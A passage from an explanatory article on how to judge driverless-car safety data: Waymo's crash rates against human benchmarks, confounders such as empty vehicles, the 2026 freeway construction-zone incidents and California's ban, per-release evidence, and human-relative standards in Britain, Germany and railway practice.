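Results for individual cities are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

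In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Waymo's estimate is corrected for unreported crashes, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the lower figure covers a wide area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's is weighted toward the dense streets its cars use. The rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is 47% below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is harsh on Waymo because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that people might not have reported to the police.

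Driverless cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, and that 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars. But airbags in Waymo's cars open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as crashes in which someone was injured, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

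The study is not completely independent, because its mileage figures come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. But they chose a different benchmark and judged the crashes themselves, so the agreement is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets.

Scanlon and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis, so little is known about how other companies' cars compare with human drivers. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types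 instead. This doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

### Why the average did not cover freeways

All these figures are for surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, one of its engineering directors said that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

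Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides resumed in July, but on November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

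Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash statistics even if the statistics had included freeways. Police crash records provide no human baseline for this kind of error because they don't show how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

A fleet's average crash rate can hide a dangerous condition even when the data include crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 2% of its miles on a new type of road, where it crashes twice as often as human drivers. On all other roads, it crashes 82% less often than they do. Its overall crash rate is still 78% lower than theirs. This is another form of the overlap problem, because millions of miles on city streets provide almost no evidence about safety in a closed freeway lane.

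The Burlingame incident also shows that errors in a fleet are not independent. Three cars made the same mistake because they all ran the same policy. A fault in one human driver's judgement does not appear in thousands of other cars on the same day. The usual confidence intervals assume independent crashes, so they may be too narrow for events with a shared cause.

Other unfamiliar conditions have caused similar problems. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions a pause in Georgia and Texas after cars drove into flooded streets, and a recall of about 3,000 vehicles after several passed stopped school buses. Waymo's statistics come from cities with almost no snow, so they provide no evidence about winter driving elsewhere. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, a self-driving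 safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the freeway incidents "concerning" and welcomed the state's firmer response.

### Each software release is a new policy

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyze. But a passenger rides with the current version, and strictly speaking, each new version starts with no driving record.

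At Waymo's present injury crash rate, a new release would need only about 2 million miles for an 85% chance of showing that it is better than human drivers, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week. Detecting a 20% increase in injury crashes over the release's predecessors, with 80% probability, would take about 250 million miles, nearly as many as the company has driven in total. A series of releases could therefore become gradually less safe while each one still easily outperformed human drivers.

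A developer can argue that the safety record of earlier releases carries over to a new one if it tests every release the same way and the changes are small. Waymo makes a version of this argument. It checks each release against set criteria before deployment and documents its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. It treats the crash statistics as evidence that this process works. The argument resembles the guarantee behind δ, which also applies to a procedure rather than to the particular policy it returns.

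The crash figures give the argument some support. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, so the rate did not rise as the fleet grew. The freeway incidents are evidence against the argument. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the cars returned to freeways in July after the company made changes, but the same kind of failure recurred. The repair had passed the approval process but did not fully work, so the company needs new evidence for construction zones.

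### Standards set relative to human drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. British courts already use a similar standard to decide whether someone drove carelessly. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. In 2025 the government was still gathering evidence for this statement and planned to put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

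A careful driver is a stricter baseline than the average driver, and using it partly answers the objection that a guarantee relative to a poor baseline is worth little. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, the minimum number of test miles would double to 550 million. But nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only to judge how its software handles particular conflicts. Waymo's injury crash rate is about a fifth of the average, so it would fail the stricter standard only if careful drivers' rate were even lower.

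In 2017, a German government ethics commission recommended that the state license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The recommendation is not law, but a 2021 German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas.

The total harm from driverless cars depends on how much they drive as well as how often they crash per mile. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty, it would drive two miles for every mile with a passenger, and the 82% reduction per mile would become a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger. That would still be a large improvement over human driving, but robotaxi trips that replace train journeys would probably increase total harm.

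Railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one of several ways to judge risk, and France adopted a similar principle in its 2021 rules for automated road transport. A new system can be worse in some respects if it is better in others, so fewer crashes at intersections could in principle make up for more danger in freeway construction zones. California's regulator did not allow that trade-off. It restricted the cars where they had shown a specific fault and let them continue on city streets.
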